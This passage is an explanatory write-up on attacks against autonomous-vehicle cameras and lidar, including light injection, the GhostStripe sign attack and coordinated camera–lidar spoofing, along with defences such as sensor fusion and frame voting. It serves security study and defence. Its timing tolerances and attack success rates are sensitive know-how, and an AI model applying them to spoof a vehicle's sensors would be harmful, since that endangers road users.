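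Radar and lidar don't depend on the camera's picture, so they may still detect a pedestrian hidden from the camera by injected light. They are much less useful for reading a sign or the colour of a traffic light. Domeke and colleagues say that a car may keep using a damaged picture if the camera reports no fault. They did not test whether other sensors would correct the effects of their attack.

Khan, Islam and Hasan found a similar gap in the 48 studies they reviewed. Authors often recommended combining sensors without testing whether this would stop their attack. Only seven studies examined attacks on systems that combine sensors, and even fewer attacked several sensors at once.

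An attacker would have to create matching false signals in both sensors to defeat a system that combines a camera and lidar. The signals would have to agree in place and time, so the attacker would need to know roughly how the sensors are positioned. Khan and colleagues estimate that the timing would have to match to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 0.7 metres in 50 milliseconds, enough to move a false pedestrian noticeably out of place. If the system also required confirmation from radar, the attacker would have to create a matching false signal there too.

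Khan and colleagues simulated an attack on both sensors by adding pictures of pedestrians to recorded camera images and corresponding points to the lidar data. This tests whether the software would accept two false signals that agree, but it assumes that the attacker can produce them. An infrared laser usually makes a coloured spot or patch, and drawing a convincing pedestrian with it would be much harder. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the whole attack is physically feasible.

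Comparing frames over time requires no extra sensor. A car could, for example, accept a sign only if at least two-thirds of the frames in a 1.5-second window give the same result. Without the cable sensor, GhostStripe produced its most common wrong result in about half the frames, so it would usually fail this test. With the cable sensor, it produced the intended result in 83 per cent of frames and would usually pass.

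A car that rejects unstable answers may also fail to recognise the real sign. To stay safe, it would have to treat the disagreement as a warning and slow down or alert the driver.
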